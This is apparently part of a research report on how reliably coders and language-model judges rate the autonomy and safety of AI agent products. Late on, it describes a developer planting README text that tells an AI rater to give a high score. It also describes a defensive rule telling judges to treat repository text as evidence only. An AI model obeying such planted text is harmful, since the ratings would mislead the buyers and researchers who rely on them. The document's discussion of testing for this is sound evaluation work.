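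Good agreement doesn't prove that the researchers followed the written rule. According to Cihon and colleagues, Dream Team and a document-analysis application called GraphRAG each have one sub-agent that needs a human, while the sub-agents that do the work run without one. The written rule assigns mixed arrangements like this to the middle level for human-in-the-loop, but the consensus scores put Dream Team at the highest level and GraphRAG at the lowest.

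The researchers may have had a good reason, since they mention that the human can be either a fallback or the main source of input, and that difference seems important. But the rubric doesn't include it, so a new coder who followed the rubric exactly would put both applications in the middle. The kappa of 0.65 is evidence that these three people shared an understanding of the attribute, but weaker evidence that other coders using the written rubric would produce the same scores.

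Coders would probably find it harder to agree when rating commercial products from their documentation than they did in this test, because the L1 to L5 scale has five levels instead of three, most of the Index's products don't publish all their code, and they don't share a framework that would give their settings the same names. On the other hand, a company may state outright on its help page whether the agent asks for approval, which a coder would otherwise have to work out from the program.

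### Judging tasks, permissions and reports

Several other studies measured agreement on related questions. They help show which kinds of judgement people make consistently, though none rated the autonomy of finished products.

Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked 52 AI experts about 844 work tasks, such as analysing financial statements to decide whether to lend someone money. The experts rated how far current AI could automate each task and how much human involvement it would need. The involvement scale runs from H1, where the AI does the task alone, to H5, where it can't function without continuous human involvement. Agreement among the experts, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.54 for automation and 0.51 for human involvement.

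An expert rating a task has to imagine the system that would do it. The rubric doesn't specify one, so one expert may imagine a chatbot and another an unreleased agent. A coder rating Claude Code at least knows which product to assess.

The alphas may also overstate agreement somewhat. At least two experts rated each task, and Shao and colleagues arranged additional reviews to keep the standard deviation of the ratings at 1 or below. They don't say whether they calculated alpha before or after this step. If they calculated it after, they had already reduced some of the largest disagreements.

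Even so, the experts agreed with each other more than the workers did when they said how much they wanted AI to take over the same tasks. Only about 5% of the variation in the workers' answers came from differences between tasks. Agreement matters more for the experts because they were trying to answer a factual question, whereas the workers were stating preferences, which can differ without anyone being wrong.

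A second set of judgements concerns when an agent should stop and ask. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) contains 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and one action the agent proposes. In one, the user asks the agent to clean up generated files in a downloads folder. The agent could move a thumbnail to the trash, from which the user can restore it, or delete it permanently. Three computer science students decided independently whether the agent should act, ask for permission, request missing information or refuse.

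Alpha was 0.44 for the four options. When Pochampally combined the last three, leaving a choice between acting and not acting, alpha rose to 0.54. The three students all agreed on about half the scenarios and gave three different answers on seven others.

The students' confidence was a poor guide to how much they agreed. One student reported the maximum confidence on 155 of the 156 scenarios, but each of the others disagreed with that student about a third of the time. Even if the Index's coders were sure of their autonomy ratings, their confidence alone would be weak evidence that someone else would have chosen the same levels.

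The students were deciding what an agent should do, whereas an agency rating describes what an agent does. Two people may agree that an agent deletes files without asking and still disagree about whether it should. But the two questions overlap at L4, because an L4 agent seeks approval for "consequential" actions. A coder has to decide which actions are consequential before deciding whether the agent asks about the right ones.

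The students agreed least on the reason for not acting. In cases where none of them thought the agent should go ahead, they had to choose between permission, missing information and refusal. The 95% interval for alpha on that choice runs from 0.01 to 0.42. This is a problem for separating L3 from L4, because that boundary depends largely on why the agent stops.

People agree even less about when to intervene. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), three annotators marked the actions at which someone should intervene on an autonomous agent. Their agreement on where to intervene was barely better than chance (alpha = 0.05). One annotator flagged 6 actions and another flagged 15, and one never used the "pause" category.

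Agreement was much higher in a study of documentation. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, had 16 volunteers grade how fully reports on AI models cover seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental costs. For each subject, a report gets 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little detail about the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the evaluation properly. Two annotators independently graded 390 items. Alpha was 0.75 for reports released with a model and 0.83 for later ones, and the two grades were identical 85% of the time.

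These annotators could cite a sentence in a report and didn't have to predict what a model would do. Pooling grades across subjects may also have raised their alpha, as it raised Cihon and colleagues' overall figure. An annotator could often guess the grade from the subject, because some subjects nearly always get the same one. For example, 92% of the developers' release reports got a 0 for coverage of the people who label data and moderate content. Reuel and colleagues don't report a separate alpha for each subject.

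### Documentation against autonomy

These results suggest that coders agree more on whether something is documented than on how autonomous a system is, though the evidence doesn't quite fit this pattern. Such a pattern would explain how the Index could have few discrepancies overall and still have unreliable autonomy levels.

| What the coders decided | Study | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| How much autonomy a written answer accepts | Choudhuri and colleagues | Weighted kappa 0.94 |
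| How fully a report covers a social impact | Reuel and colleagues | Alpha 0.75 and 0.83 |
| Whether a tool call carried out the intended action | Pochampally | Kappa 0.69 |
| How agents interact; whether they consult a human | Cihon and colleagues | Kappa 0.67 and 0.65 |
| Whether an agent should act | Pochampally | Alpha 0.54 |
| How far AI could automate a task; how much human involvement it needs | Shao and colleagues | Alpha 0.54 and 0.51 |
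| How observable a system is; what actions it can take | Cihon and colleagues | Kappa 0.47 and 0.30 |

The highest figure in the table, a kappa of 0.94, is for a judgement about autonomy. Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, asked 448 developers at Microsoft where they did and didn't want AI involved in their work. They placed the written answers on a five-level scale, from no AI involvement to full automation. The levels are also numbered L1 to L5 but differ from the Index's. At L3, for instance, the AI may do the work, but the result takes effect only after the developer approves it. Two researchers independently coded the answers of 67 participants to measure agreement.

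The lenient quadratic weights raised the agreement score, but the rubric also left little to judgement. It listed phrases that counted as signs of refusal, approval, veto and so on, and the coders checked for these in a fixed order, stopping at the first match. If an answer fell between two levels, they could give it a label such as L2-L3, and did so in about 8% of cases. One of the two coders had no part in developing the procedure, so their agreement didn't come from having written the rules together.

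Cihon and colleagues' results don't fit the pattern either. The researchers agreed less on observability than on whether agents consult a human, even though observability includes whether a program keeps logs, which is close to a question about documentation.

A better explanation may be that coders agree when they have the same fixed evidence and a rubric that explains how to interpret it. A developer's survey answer is a few sentences long and contains everything relevant. To rate a product's autonomy, coders have to use help pages, settings, demonstrations and updates, which may contradict each other. The rubric would need to specify which source takes priority, and the Index's short definitions of L1 to L5 don't.

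Agreement also depends on the kind of question. In Pochampally's study, two reviewers of the same 200 tool calls agreed 97% of the time on whether a call carried out the intended action (kappa 0.69), but when they also judged whether it was correct, kappa was only 0.17. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) reports a similar result, though its raters were mostly language models. They agreed far more on which agreement coefficient a paper had used than on whether its authors had misused it.

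The studies differ in their coders, materials, number of levels and choice of coefficient, so the order of the rows in the table is only suggestive. A controlled test would ask the same people, for each of the Index's products, whether the documentation mentions an approval prompt and what level of autonomy the product has. If agreement were much lower on the second question, differences between coders or products couldn't explain the gap.

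### Robots and a large survey

Researchers in other fields have rated the autonomy of real systems for years, but they don't always check whether coders agree. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) classified 49 robots that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared for sale. It put 42 at Level 1 (the surgeon controls every movement), four at Level 2 and three at Level 3. One researcher did the screening. The paper doesn't mention a second coder for the autonomy levels and reports no agreement figure.

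Even a second coder might not have told us much about how reliable the ratings are. Someone who wrote "Level 1" for all 49 robots would match 86% of the published levels, but with a kappa of 0. The most informative cases are the robots above Level 1, and there are only seven of them.

There is some reason to expect disagreement about those seven. TSolution One, a robot that mills bone for knee and hip replacements, plans the operation from the patient's anatomy and then cuts while the surgeon watches. Lee and colleagues rate it Level 3, but *Surgery 4.0*, an article about the future of operating rooms, puts robots that mill bone from a surgeon-approved plan at Level 4.

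This isn't a reliability test, because the definitions may differ. Lee and colleagues' scale draws a fairly fine distinction between Level 3, where the robot proposes plans for the surgeon to choose from or revise, and Level 4, where the robot picks the best plan itself and the surgeon approves it. A reader who knows only that the surgeon approved the plan can't tell which level applies. The L1 to L5 scale for AI agents has much the same problem when an agent suggests something and a person approves it.

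The largest test of autonomy ratings on real systems involved members of the public. For *Classifying AI Systems* (Aiken, 2021), published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, more than 360 people made over 1,800 classifications of AI systems then in use, based on short descriptions drawn from public information. Each person saw five of 15 systems, according to CSET's *Classifying AI Systems Survey Instrument*, and half of the participants had no rubric.

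People consistently chose the right level for a system's impact but struggled with its autonomy, whichever version of the scheme they used. Cihon and colleagues found the reverse, if actions and environment are counted as impact, as they are in their taxonomy. The results may differ because the raters read different material. Someone reading a description can probably guess that a missile defence system has a high impact, while someone reading code has to trace what each tool can reach.

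Aiken measured how often people gave consistent and accurate answers instead of calculating kappa, so the results can't be compared directly with the coefficients above. The systems predate today's AI agents, and the respondents weren't trained coders. But the survey included an experiment in which different people used different versions of the scheme, so Aiken could see what made their answers better.

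### What raises agreement, and what it costs

In CSET's survey, people were better at classifying autonomy when the levels were "action", "decision" and "perception" than when they were "high", "medium" and "low". Seeing the rubric also helped. The best versions more than doubled the share of consistent and accurate answers compared with the worst. The worst was a high/medium/low version without a rubric, according to CSET's *Classifying AI Systems* website.

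Coders can apply the label "action" more easily than "high autonomy" because it refers to something they can look for. But it applies to an agent that deletes a temporary file, to one that transfers a company's money, and to nearly all the products in the Index. Coders might agree almost perfectly on the label and still learn very little about which agent has more freedom.

Worked examples have a similar drawback. Reuel and colleagues gave their annotators model phrases for some of the grades: "We check for X" gets a 1, while a score on a named benchmark gets a 2. Annotators can then easily grade a report without being experts on privacy or carbon emissions, but a detailed account of a badly designed test can get a 3. Reuel and colleagues say that they assessed whether reporting was present, not whether the evaluations were sound. The grades therefore don't measure how responsibly a company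 behaves, even though the annotators agreed closely on them.

Coders who use Choudhuri and colleagues' lists of phrases can also misread what a person meant. One developer hoped that a manager could specify what to test "and AI handles it". The researchers classify this as full automation. That may be what the developer wanted, but it isn't clear from the quoted sentence whether anyone would look at the tests before using them. Coders who follow the same list will agree about such an answer even if the list is wrong. A rubric for products could have the same weakness if "works autonomously" on a marketing page counted as a sign of L5.

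Calibration is less restrictive, because coders can keep a broad definition and agree on how to apply it. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), a study of conversations with an AI agent that helps people reflect, two coders compared their answers on 40 messages and revised the rubric where they had disagreed. They then coded 200 new messages. Kappa was at least 0.65 on ten of twelve items, and the two exceptions were the rarest codes. There is no kappa from before the revision, so we can't tell how much of this agreement was due to calibration.

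Coders who calibrate together may come to share habits that the rubric doesn't include. Cihon and colleagues' different scores for Dream Team and GraphRAG could be an example. Someone who joins the project later, or a company that applies the rubric to its own agent, has only the written version. A team could test for such habits by calibrating two coders and then giving the finished rubric to a third who took no part in the calibration.

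Merging categories is the simplest way to raise agreement. In *DelegationBench*, it raised alpha from 0.44 to 0.54, but the merged category no longer distinguishes an agent that needs permission from one that needs a fact. On the L1 to L5 scale, merging L3 and L4 would remove the hardest boundary, but it would also group agents that regularly consult their users with agents that stop only when blocked, a difference a buyer would probably want to know about.

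Coders can agree perfectly without considering what a scenario means. *DelegationBench* includes, as a deliberate counterexample, a rule that looks only for certain words. Pochampally wrote it after seeing the scenarios. If the text contains a phrase about missing information, the answer is to request information. If it contains a risky word outside the user's instruction, the answer is to ask permission. Otherwise, the agent should act. Any two people who applied this rule would agree every time, and it matched the students' majority answer on 69% of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten language models in the study.

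But the scenarios include 48 pairs meant to differ in a single feature, such as whether the user can undo the action. The rule's answer changed in only nine of these pairs. The students did better, though their votes moved in the expected direction in only 20.

Researchers could test a rubric for agency in the same way. They would write two descriptions of a product that differ in only one fact, such as whether the agent asks before it spends money, and give each to different coders. If the ratings are the same, the coders may be agreeing about something other than autonomy.

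## Can language models do the coding?

A language model could supply the second set of ratings that the AI Agent Index lacks. The Index's seven coders covered its 30 products only once. In *AgentStripes*, Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026) had language models answer 40 questions about each of 30 open-source agents three times, for 3,600 answers, and then repeated the whole exercise. Anthropic has Claude score the autonomy of individual tool calls, which are too numerous for people to read.

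Cheap coding by language models would also help keep ratings current. Several of the Index's entries describe products that have since changed or closed. A team could run a model on the current help pages every month with the same instructions, whereas human coders leave, get tired and may gradually change how they apply a rubric.

But a model can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. *Measurement Without Validity* gives the example of a program that grades answers to "What is the capital of France?" by looking for the word "Paris". It will mark "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" as correct every time. Similarly, a model that rates Claude Code L3 in ten runs out of ten may disagree with every other coder, and its rating may be wrong.

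### Stability and agreement

*Measurement Without Validity* measured both. Its author coded 55 papers, most of them about evaluating AI agents, on four questions: which agreement coefficient the researchers reported, if any; how they organised their raters; what kind of scale the raters used; and whether the coefficient suited that design. Three models from different companies then coded the full text of each paper five times without seeing the author's answers, giving 825 readings in total.

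| Model | Same answer across five runs (which coefficient) | Alpha with the author (which coefficient) | Alpha with the author (whether it was suitable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma (Google) | 100% | 0.924 | 0.731 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 98% | 0.750 | 0.412 |
| Nemotron (NVIDIA) | 95% | 0.873 | 0.604 |

Qwen gave more consistent answers than Nemotron when the coding was repeated, but it agreed less with the author. If the author's answers were right, choosing the more consistent model would have meant choosing the less accurate one. Those answers may not always have been right, since they came from one person, who also devised the coding scheme.

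All four coders together agreed most on which coefficient a paper reported (alpha 0.834). They agreed less on whether the coefficient was suitable (0.536), the type of scale (0.525), and how the researchers organised their raters (0.371). The author's explanation is that a coefficient's name is printed in the paper, while the other questions call for interpretation. This explanation is probably incomplete, because papers usually print the number of raters too, yet Qwen and the author hardly agreed on how the raters were organised (0.029). A paper can describe several rating exercises, and the coders may have picked different ones.

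The disagreement affected the study's main result. The author coded 80% of the papers as using an unsuitable coefficient, reporting one incompletely or having none, but the figure ranged from 61% to 84% across the four coders. The choice of model could change a statistic such as "the share of products at L4 or above" by as much, even if each model gave the same answers every time.

The models also made mistakes that a human coder would be less likely to make. They had to quote the sentence that supported each answer, and on the three questions about coefficients, raters and scales, 8–10% of the quotations weren't in the paper. Qwen broke one of the written rules in 36 of the 127 cases where the rule applied, while the other models never did.

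Models don't always give the same rating twice, either. According to *Measurement Without Validity*, Haldar and Hockenmaier found that when models scored open-ended writing repeatedly, their ratings varied so much that in the worst case they were almost arbitrary. A team should therefore first check whether a model can reproduce its own ratings, because if it can't, it won't agree consistently with anyone else's.

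### Forty capabilities in thirty repositories

Naik and colleagues used language models to rate real agents on engineering maturity rather than agency. Each release received a level from 0 to 7 "stripes", based on whether its developers had built it to be reliable, safe and observable.

Some of the 40 capabilities concern the same facts as an autonomy rating: whether consequential actions wait for a person's approval, whether a run can go on without limit, and whether the agent can ask about an unclear request. But a high rating on one of these capabilities means that the agent has a good safeguard, however much freedom it has. An agent that works alone all night in a secure sandbox, with a spending limit, could score well on maturity and still be rated L5 for autonomy. Browser Use, which the Index rates L5 for autonomy, scores 42 out of 100 for maturity, and neither figure could be worked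 out from the other.

Ordinary programs scan the repository for facts such as passwords left in the code, and some of these facts limit the rating a capability can receive. Another program assembles a dossier of up to 90,000 characters of documentation and code. Three "judges", almost all of them copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, then rate each capability from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong) and quote their evidence. They abstain if the answer could be in a file they haven't received. Software checks that the quotations exist and, if at least two judges gave an acceptable rating, takes the median. Fixed rules turn the ratings into a level.

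The strength of the evidence has a separate scale. A strong safeguard gets a rating of 3 with evidence level E1 if it appears only in the documentation, and E2 if it is found in the code. Higher levels require running the system, and the highest requires tests by someone independent of both the developer and the assessor. Agency ratings could also include an evidence level, since the Index's notation doesn't distinguish an L4 based on a help page from an L4 observed in test runs.

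Since the judges worked from documents and code alone, no agent could get more than two stripes. Seventeen repositories got one stripe and one got two. The judges couldn't give the other 12 a definite level because they hadn't received the files they needed. The median repository had more than 130 text files in the part under assessment, while the judges received a median of 11. In LangChain's deepagents, for example, the code changes the limit on how many steps a run can take, but the new limit was in a file the judges hadn't received.

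In every case like this that affected a level, the missing material was in the repository, where a human coder could have opened the file. But the judges abstained instead of guessing, so the failure was visible.

### Same evidence, different evidence

To test reproducibility, Naik and colleagues gave the same dossiers to a new panel of three Claude judges. They also compared panels on 22 repositories whose dossiers had mostly changed because an update had altered which files the software selected. When a level was uncertain, they used the lowest possible one.

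| | Same dossier | Dossier changed |
|---|---|---|
| Levels that matched | 27 of 30 | 11 of 22 |
| Kappa for levels (95% interval) | 0.79 (0.52 to 1.00) | 0.09 (−0.24 to 0.42) |
| Alpha for capability ratings | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Kappa for whether a level-deciding capability could be rated at all | 0.81 | 0.29 |

The levels matched on 27 of 30 repositories, but nearly every repository was at zero or one stripe, so two panels that assigned levels at random in those proportions would match on about 16. Corrected for chance, the agreement was still good (kappa = 0.79). When the evidence changed, however, the levels agreed no better than chance.

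The capability ratings agreed well in both comparisons, but alpha leaves out any capability that only one panel rated. Such a capability can still affect the level, because some capabilities act as gates. If a gate is missing or unrated, it can hold down the whole level, however good the other ratings are. When a dossier changed, often one panel could rate a gate and the other couldn't. The alpha of 0.81 therefore did not reflect the fact that half the levels had changed.

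In a smaller experiment, Naik and colleagues changed the order in which the program filled the dossier, so that files with names suggesting a safeguard came first. This changed the dossiers of nine repositories. Of their 54 safety ratings, 23 changed, compared with 6 of 54 when two panels read the same dossier. None of the nine levels changed.

When a model rates a product like Claude Code, the pages it finds by searching the web serve as the dossier. Two searches can return different pages, and the page on automatic approval may appear in only one of them. A model that gives stable ratings from a fixed set of archived pages could therefore give much less stable ones when it has to find the pages itself.

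Even the 27 matches are evidence of stability rather than agreement between coders, because both panels used the same model and instructions. *Measurement Without Validity* calls it a misuse to calculate an inter-rater coefficient from repeated runs of one model, because there is no second rater. Naik and colleagues, who used no human raters, acknowledge that judges from one model family make correlated errors, so the judges' agreement overstates their independence.

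### Agreement on each capability

Among the three judges on the first panel, alpha was 0.85 for all capabilities together, but it varied widely by capability. For ten of the 40, it fell below Krippendorff's lower limit of 0.667. The table shows eight capabilities, including those closest to autonomy and action scope.

| Capability | Judges' ratings at 0 / 1 / 2 / 3 | Alpha (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
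| The agent can ask about an unclear request | 17 / 4 / 33 / 0 | 0.99 (0.94 to 1.00) |
| A run can't continue without limit | 0 / 9 / 45 / 24 | 0.84 (0.63 to 0.97) |
| Generated code runs in isolation | 9 / 36 / 22 / 0 | 0.75 (0.45 to 0.93) |
| Consequential actions need approval or have other limits | 10 / 35 / 36 / 6 | 0.74 (0.53 to 0.86) |
| Someone can pause or stop a run | 1 / 4 / 56 / 16 | 0.72 (0.40 to 0.92) |
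| Someone else can run the agent from the instructions | 0 / 5 / 74 / 1 | 0.50 (−0.03 to 1.00) |
| Outside content reaches the model as data, not instructions | 0 / 12 / 62 / 2 | 0.37 (0.01 to 0.64) |
| The agent's instructions are explicit and in one place | 0 / 1 / 75 / 0 | 0.00 (−0.04 to 0.00) |

The zero in the last row is an extreme case of the prevalence effect. Of 76 ratings, 75 were the same. When exactly one rating differs from all the others, alpha is always 0, because chance would also produce one mismatch. The judges may have been right about every repository but one, or they may have given a 2 to anything that had a prompt file, and alpha would be 0 in either case.

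The 0.99 in the first row covers only the 17 repositories that at least two judges rated. Most or all of the judges abstained on the other 13, so alpha describes the cases in which the answer was easy to find. It is also easier to judge whether an agent can ask a question than why it does, and a coder needs to know why to choose between L3 and L4.

Alpha was only 0.22 on whether errors are reported or handled instead of being silently ignored. Gwet's AC1 for the same capability, calculated on whether the agent met the minimum standard, was 0.92. The judges nearly always said that it did. Agreement on shortfalls matters most for a safety check, and it measured 0.25. When at least one judge in a pair found a shortfall, the two rarely agreed on it.

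The ratings also depended on instructions that didn't quite match the published rubric. Under the rubric, a safeguard that the user has to switch on can score at most 1. Naik and colleagues added this rule after the first judging, and no judge received it, so the judges decided for themselves how to treat optional safeguards. Cihon and colleagues' scores suggest that human coders also depart from their written rules. With a model, at least, anyone can read the prompt to see exactly which rules it was given.

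The prompt also told judges to give a 2 when nothing in the agent could cause the problem in question, which would be a serious problem in an agency rating. An agent that can't take consequential actions got the same rating as one that takes them only with approval, although their action scopes are very different. Judges who followed the instruction perfectly would agree, but their rating wouldn't show this difference. The next version of the scheme will record the capability as "not applicable" instead.

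### How the Index used GPT-5.2

Staufer and colleagues used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, for a more modest job: checking entries that people had already written. For each product and field, the model received the field's definition, the current entry and a list of known sources, and searched the web for official pages about the product. In a second request, the model turned the results into a proposed entry with links, a confidence rating and notes on any discrepancies. One of the human coders then compared the two entries side by side, checked the model's sources and decided whether to change the current entry.

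This is a sensible way to catch errors, because a person filling in the same field for 30 products can easily miss a help page or copy an old price, and a fresh search may find the missed page or the current price. The links make each proposal quick to check, and the human check protects the Index from invented sources.

But both prompts included the existing entry, so the model, like the Index's human reviewers, was checking an answer it had already seen rather than coding independently. The human coder also made the final decision, so the published entry is not a second opinion.

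The prompts also asked for a list of single facts, each with a link. This format suits a release date better than an autonomy level.

Fairly small changes would turn this check into a reliability test. The team could remove the current entry from both prompts, ask the model for a level, and save its answer before anyone compared it with the published one. Experience with AgentStripes suggests agreement would be noticeably lower if the model searched for its own evidence than if it received the human coder's archived pages.

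### What would count as validation

The most important missing evidence is a set of blind human ratings, in which at least two people rate the same products as the models without seeing the models' answers or each other's. Two are needed because a model's disagreement with one person is hard to interpret without knowing how often people disagree, and on some attributes they disagree a lot. Naik and colleagues propose a similar study, with rules fixed before the assessments begin and human experts who had no part in developing the scheme. The team changed its own software three times, and then the rules, after seeing results for the 30 repositories.

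Shi and colleagues had a language model rate software written by coding agents, though it rated the quality of the software rather than the agency of the agents. They settled the human scores first, then gave the model the rubric the human raters had used. Its scores didn't match the human ones well enough, so they rewrote its instructions over several rounds without changing the human scores. It eventually agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but only on several of the 11 dimensions. Anyone who tunes a model this way for agency ratings should test it on products not used in the tuning, because the instructions may fit only the products they were tuned on.

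The models should also come from more than one family. Qwen's unusual answers in *Measurement Without Validity* stood out only because two other companies' models had coded the same papers. Ahmed and colleagues, whose study Naik and colleagues cite, found across ten annotation tasks that agreement among models predicted agreement with humans. But adding models doesn't guarantee better ratings. In a study by Gurram, described in *Measurement Without Validity*, a group of three models agreed with human annotators less well (kappa 0.43) than GPT-4o-mini did alone (0.57), while the humans agreed with each other at 0.84. Those models are old now, but there is no obvious reason why a majority vote would remove an error that most of the models share.

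Model coders, unlike human coders, need to be tested on whether they follow instructions planted in the material they rate. For example, a developer could add text to a README file telling any AI model that reads it to give a high rating. Naik and colleagues instructed their judges to treat everything in a repository as evidence and never as instructions, but they haven't yet used planted text to test whether this works. If ratings start to influence which agents companies buy, developers will have a reason to plant such text.

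The test would also need more than the Index's 30 products. Naik and colleagues estimate that they would need about 170 agents to measure the kappa for their levels to within 0.10, and between 90 and 200 to do the same for the alpha of a single capability. If agency ratings vary about as much as theirs, coding all 95 of the Index's original candidates would narrow the estimate of kappa to within about 0.13, which would be enough to tell good agreement from poor.

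Finally, the results should include a separate alpha for each attribute, because the overall alpha can be 0.85 even when the alpha for one attribute is 0.22. Separate figures would also help a team decide which attributes to let models code. If models matched the blind human ratings on whether a product has an approval prompt but not on whether it is at L3 or L4, the team could let models update the approval field and have people decide the levels.

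## How much do the ratings depend on what developers disclose?

Coders can rate only what they can find, and developers have published nothing about many features of their agents. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 227 of the AI Agent Index's 1,350 fields (17%). Most of these gaps concern safety. The team found nothing for 135 of the 240 safety fields (56%), compared with roughly 8% of the other fields.

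The effect of missing information on autonomy levels is harder to see, because coders can nearly always write down a level even when the documents are inconclusive. They tend to record a wide range or a doubtful number instead of leaving a blank.

### What a blank means

Enterprise platforms have the most empty safety fields, at 66%, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat products. Claude Code is the only product with information in all eight safety fields, while Manus and Moonshot AI's agent each have information in only one.

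Coders wrote "None" when they had confirmed that something was absent and "None found" when they found no public information about it. The Browser Use entry lists approval requirements as "None", so the coder was confident that the product has no approval step. The entry for Comet, Perplexity's browser, lists sandboxing as "None found", so Comet may lack a sandbox, or it may have one that Perplexity hasn't publicly described.

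A "None found" therefore can't count as a low or a high score. Twenty-three of the 30 products have no information about third-party testing, and outsiders may have privately tested anywhere from none to all 23. Scoring these blanks as zero would measure disclosure rather than testing. Leaving them out of an average is no safer, because it assumes that the undocumented products resemble the documented ones.

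Differences in disclosure may also distort comparisons between countries. Only one of the five Chinese products has a documented safety framework, but the AI Agent Index warns on its home page that this may reflect documentation practices rather than a lack of safety frameworks.

A blank in the safety field for known incidents may be good news. That field is the only one that the coder left at "None found" for ChatGPT Agent. Staufer and colleagues name Claude Code as the only product with information in all eight fields, so they must have counted ChatGPT Agent's lack of known incidents as missing information. Claude Code has an entry in that field because of an espionage campaign. Manus also has a reported incident, so the incident field is presumably the only safety field with information for Manus.

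Only eight products have known incidents, so this field could account for up to 22 of the 135 gaps. If it accounts for all 22, leaving it out lowers the share of empty safety fields only from 56% to 54%. Leaving it out matters more when comparing two products, especially if one has few other fields filled.

It also isn't always clear whether an entry counts as blank. The coder wrote "None found" for how users can monitor their ChatGPT usage, then added that the product announces when a user has reached the limit. The University of Cambridge's news release about the Index, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, gives the number of empty fields as 198, whereas the Index's paper and website now give 227. Reclassifying borderline entries like the ChatGPT one could explain such a difference, but so could new searches.

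### A level for every product

The Index's entries for ChatGPT, ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code, Comet and Browser Use have a total of 30 fields on autonomy and control. Only one, the ChatGPT field on usage, is marked "None found". All six products have an autonomy level. Four are from OpenAI or Anthropic, which publish a lot, so the other 24 entries may have more gaps.

In the AI Agent Index, the coder based the autonomy levels of Comet and Browser Use on not having seen certain controls, but based Claude Code's on modes that Anthropic describes. Comet and Browser Use also have the least safety information of the six products, with four and two of the eight fields filled, while the other four products have at least six filled. Staufer and colleagues conclude that Comet "combines the highest autonomy in the Index with minimal safety disclosure". The two findings aren't independent, though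 the conclusion may be true. If Perplexity had published a list of actions that need approval, Comet would have had better disclosure and probably a lower autonomy rating.

The AI Agent Index lists Comet's approval requirements as "Not applicable", a label for fields that are irrelevant to a product. Approval is clearly relevant to a browser that Perplexity advertises for ordering groceries. A better label would have been "UNSURE", which the coders' instructions reserve for information that might exist somewhere.

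Missing information can also lower a rating. If a developer never mentions that its agent can start work on a schedule, a coder may rate only what happens in the chat window. But missing information probably raises ratings more often than it lowers them, because developers tend to advertise what an agent can do and say less about what restrains it. The 2024 edition of the AI Agent Index found ample information on capabilities and little on safety. The 2025 edition lists published capability benchmarks for nine products, and no published results from internal safety tests for 25.

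### The developer's own words

Developers also supply much of the wording. Coders had instructions to copy each product's short description from its main marketing headline. Other sources included help pages, company blogs and demonstration videos from developer conferences. Developers choose the tasks in their demonstrations and are unlikely to pick one in which the agent gets stuck and has to ask for help.

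The approvals field in the AI Agent Index's *Codex* entry consists entirely of a quotation from OpenAI. The quotation includes useful facts, such as that every edit or command needs approval until the user marks a folder as trusted. But it opens with the claim that Codex "starts conservatively", which is OpenAI's judgement of its own product, and the coders were supposed to record findings rather than interpretations.

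Marketing can count against a developer too. Browser Use advertises that its agent can get past "any captcha or anti-bot systems automatically". The coder took this to suggest that the product ignores robots.txt, a file listing the pages that a website's owner wants automated visitors to avoid. The inference is plausible, but getting past a captcha is different from ignoring robots.txt, and the coder didn't test whether the product does either. A company whose product did both might have received a "None found" if it hadn't advertised them.

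### Which errors get corrected

On 12 December 2025, Staufer and colleagues emailed each developer a link to the draft entries and asked for corrections by 11 January. They report that 23% responded in some form and they received substantive comments on four of the 30 products. They don't say what the 23% is a percentage of, but it could be seven of the 30 products or five of the 22 companies that make them.

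The response rate for the 2024 edition was 36%, according to Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Develop an AI Agent Index to Inform Governance of Agentic Systems*. Staufer and colleagues attribute the later fall to the 2024 edition's inclusion of academic projects, whose developers were more willing to reply. A deadline just after the Christmas holidays probably also reduced responses.

Corrections make individual entries more accurate but can bias the whole set, because developers have more reason to report some errors than others. Suppose a coder gets 10 of the 30 products wrong, rating five a level too high and five a level too low. The average level is still correct. If only the developers of the overrated products report the errors, those five ratings are fixed, but the average becomes 0.17 levels too low.

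In the safety fields, companies that reply will probably look more transparent than equally open companies that don't. Developers will point out published tests that the coders missed, but they are unlikely to report that the coders gave them too much credit.

Whether a developer wants a higher or lower autonomy rating depends on its customers. A company that sells to banks may object to an L5 rating, while one that promises to take over repetitive work may object to an L2. If more buyers adopt rules like those in TrustX ARC, under which an L5 rating is enough to make an agent high-risk, developers will have a stronger reason to argue for lower ratings.

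In the 2025 edition, the comments must have had little effect on the average. Even if each of the four sets had lowered a product's rating by one level, the average would have fallen by only 0.13. The effect on a single product could be much larger, but readers can't check because the correspondence is confidential. Developers influence the ratings far more through what they publish before the coding starts than through their comments.

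### When companies write the report

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best-documented example of how disclosure affects scores. It scores companies that develop large AI models on what they disclose, not on how agentic their products are. A company gets a point for each of 100 indicators on which it discloses enough, such as how much computing power it used to train its main model. A company that discloses nothing on an indicator should therefore get zero for it, whereas a rating of how agentic a system is should not treat missing information as a zero.

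For the first edition of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), two coders scored ten companies using public information, and the companies could then dispute their scores. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes how the later editions changed this method.

| Edition | Indicators | Source of the information | Companies | Average score | Top score |
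|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Original 100 | The researchers' own search | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | Same 100 | Reports from the companies | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | Revised 100 | Reports from seven companies; the researchers' search for six | 13 | 40.7 | 95 |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from companies disclosing new information when asked. Their reports gave new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Subtracting 16.6 from the 2024 average leaves about 41, not far above the 2023 figure. This is a rough estimate, because the two editions covered different companies.

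The rise was still real, since the public knew more afterwards, but much of what the companies disclosed had already been true. Several explained, for example, that they used no human labour to create training data. An outsider who guessed at their practices from the earlier silence could easily have been wrong. An agent's autonomy rating could likewise change if its developer published a fuller help page, even if the agent stayed the same.

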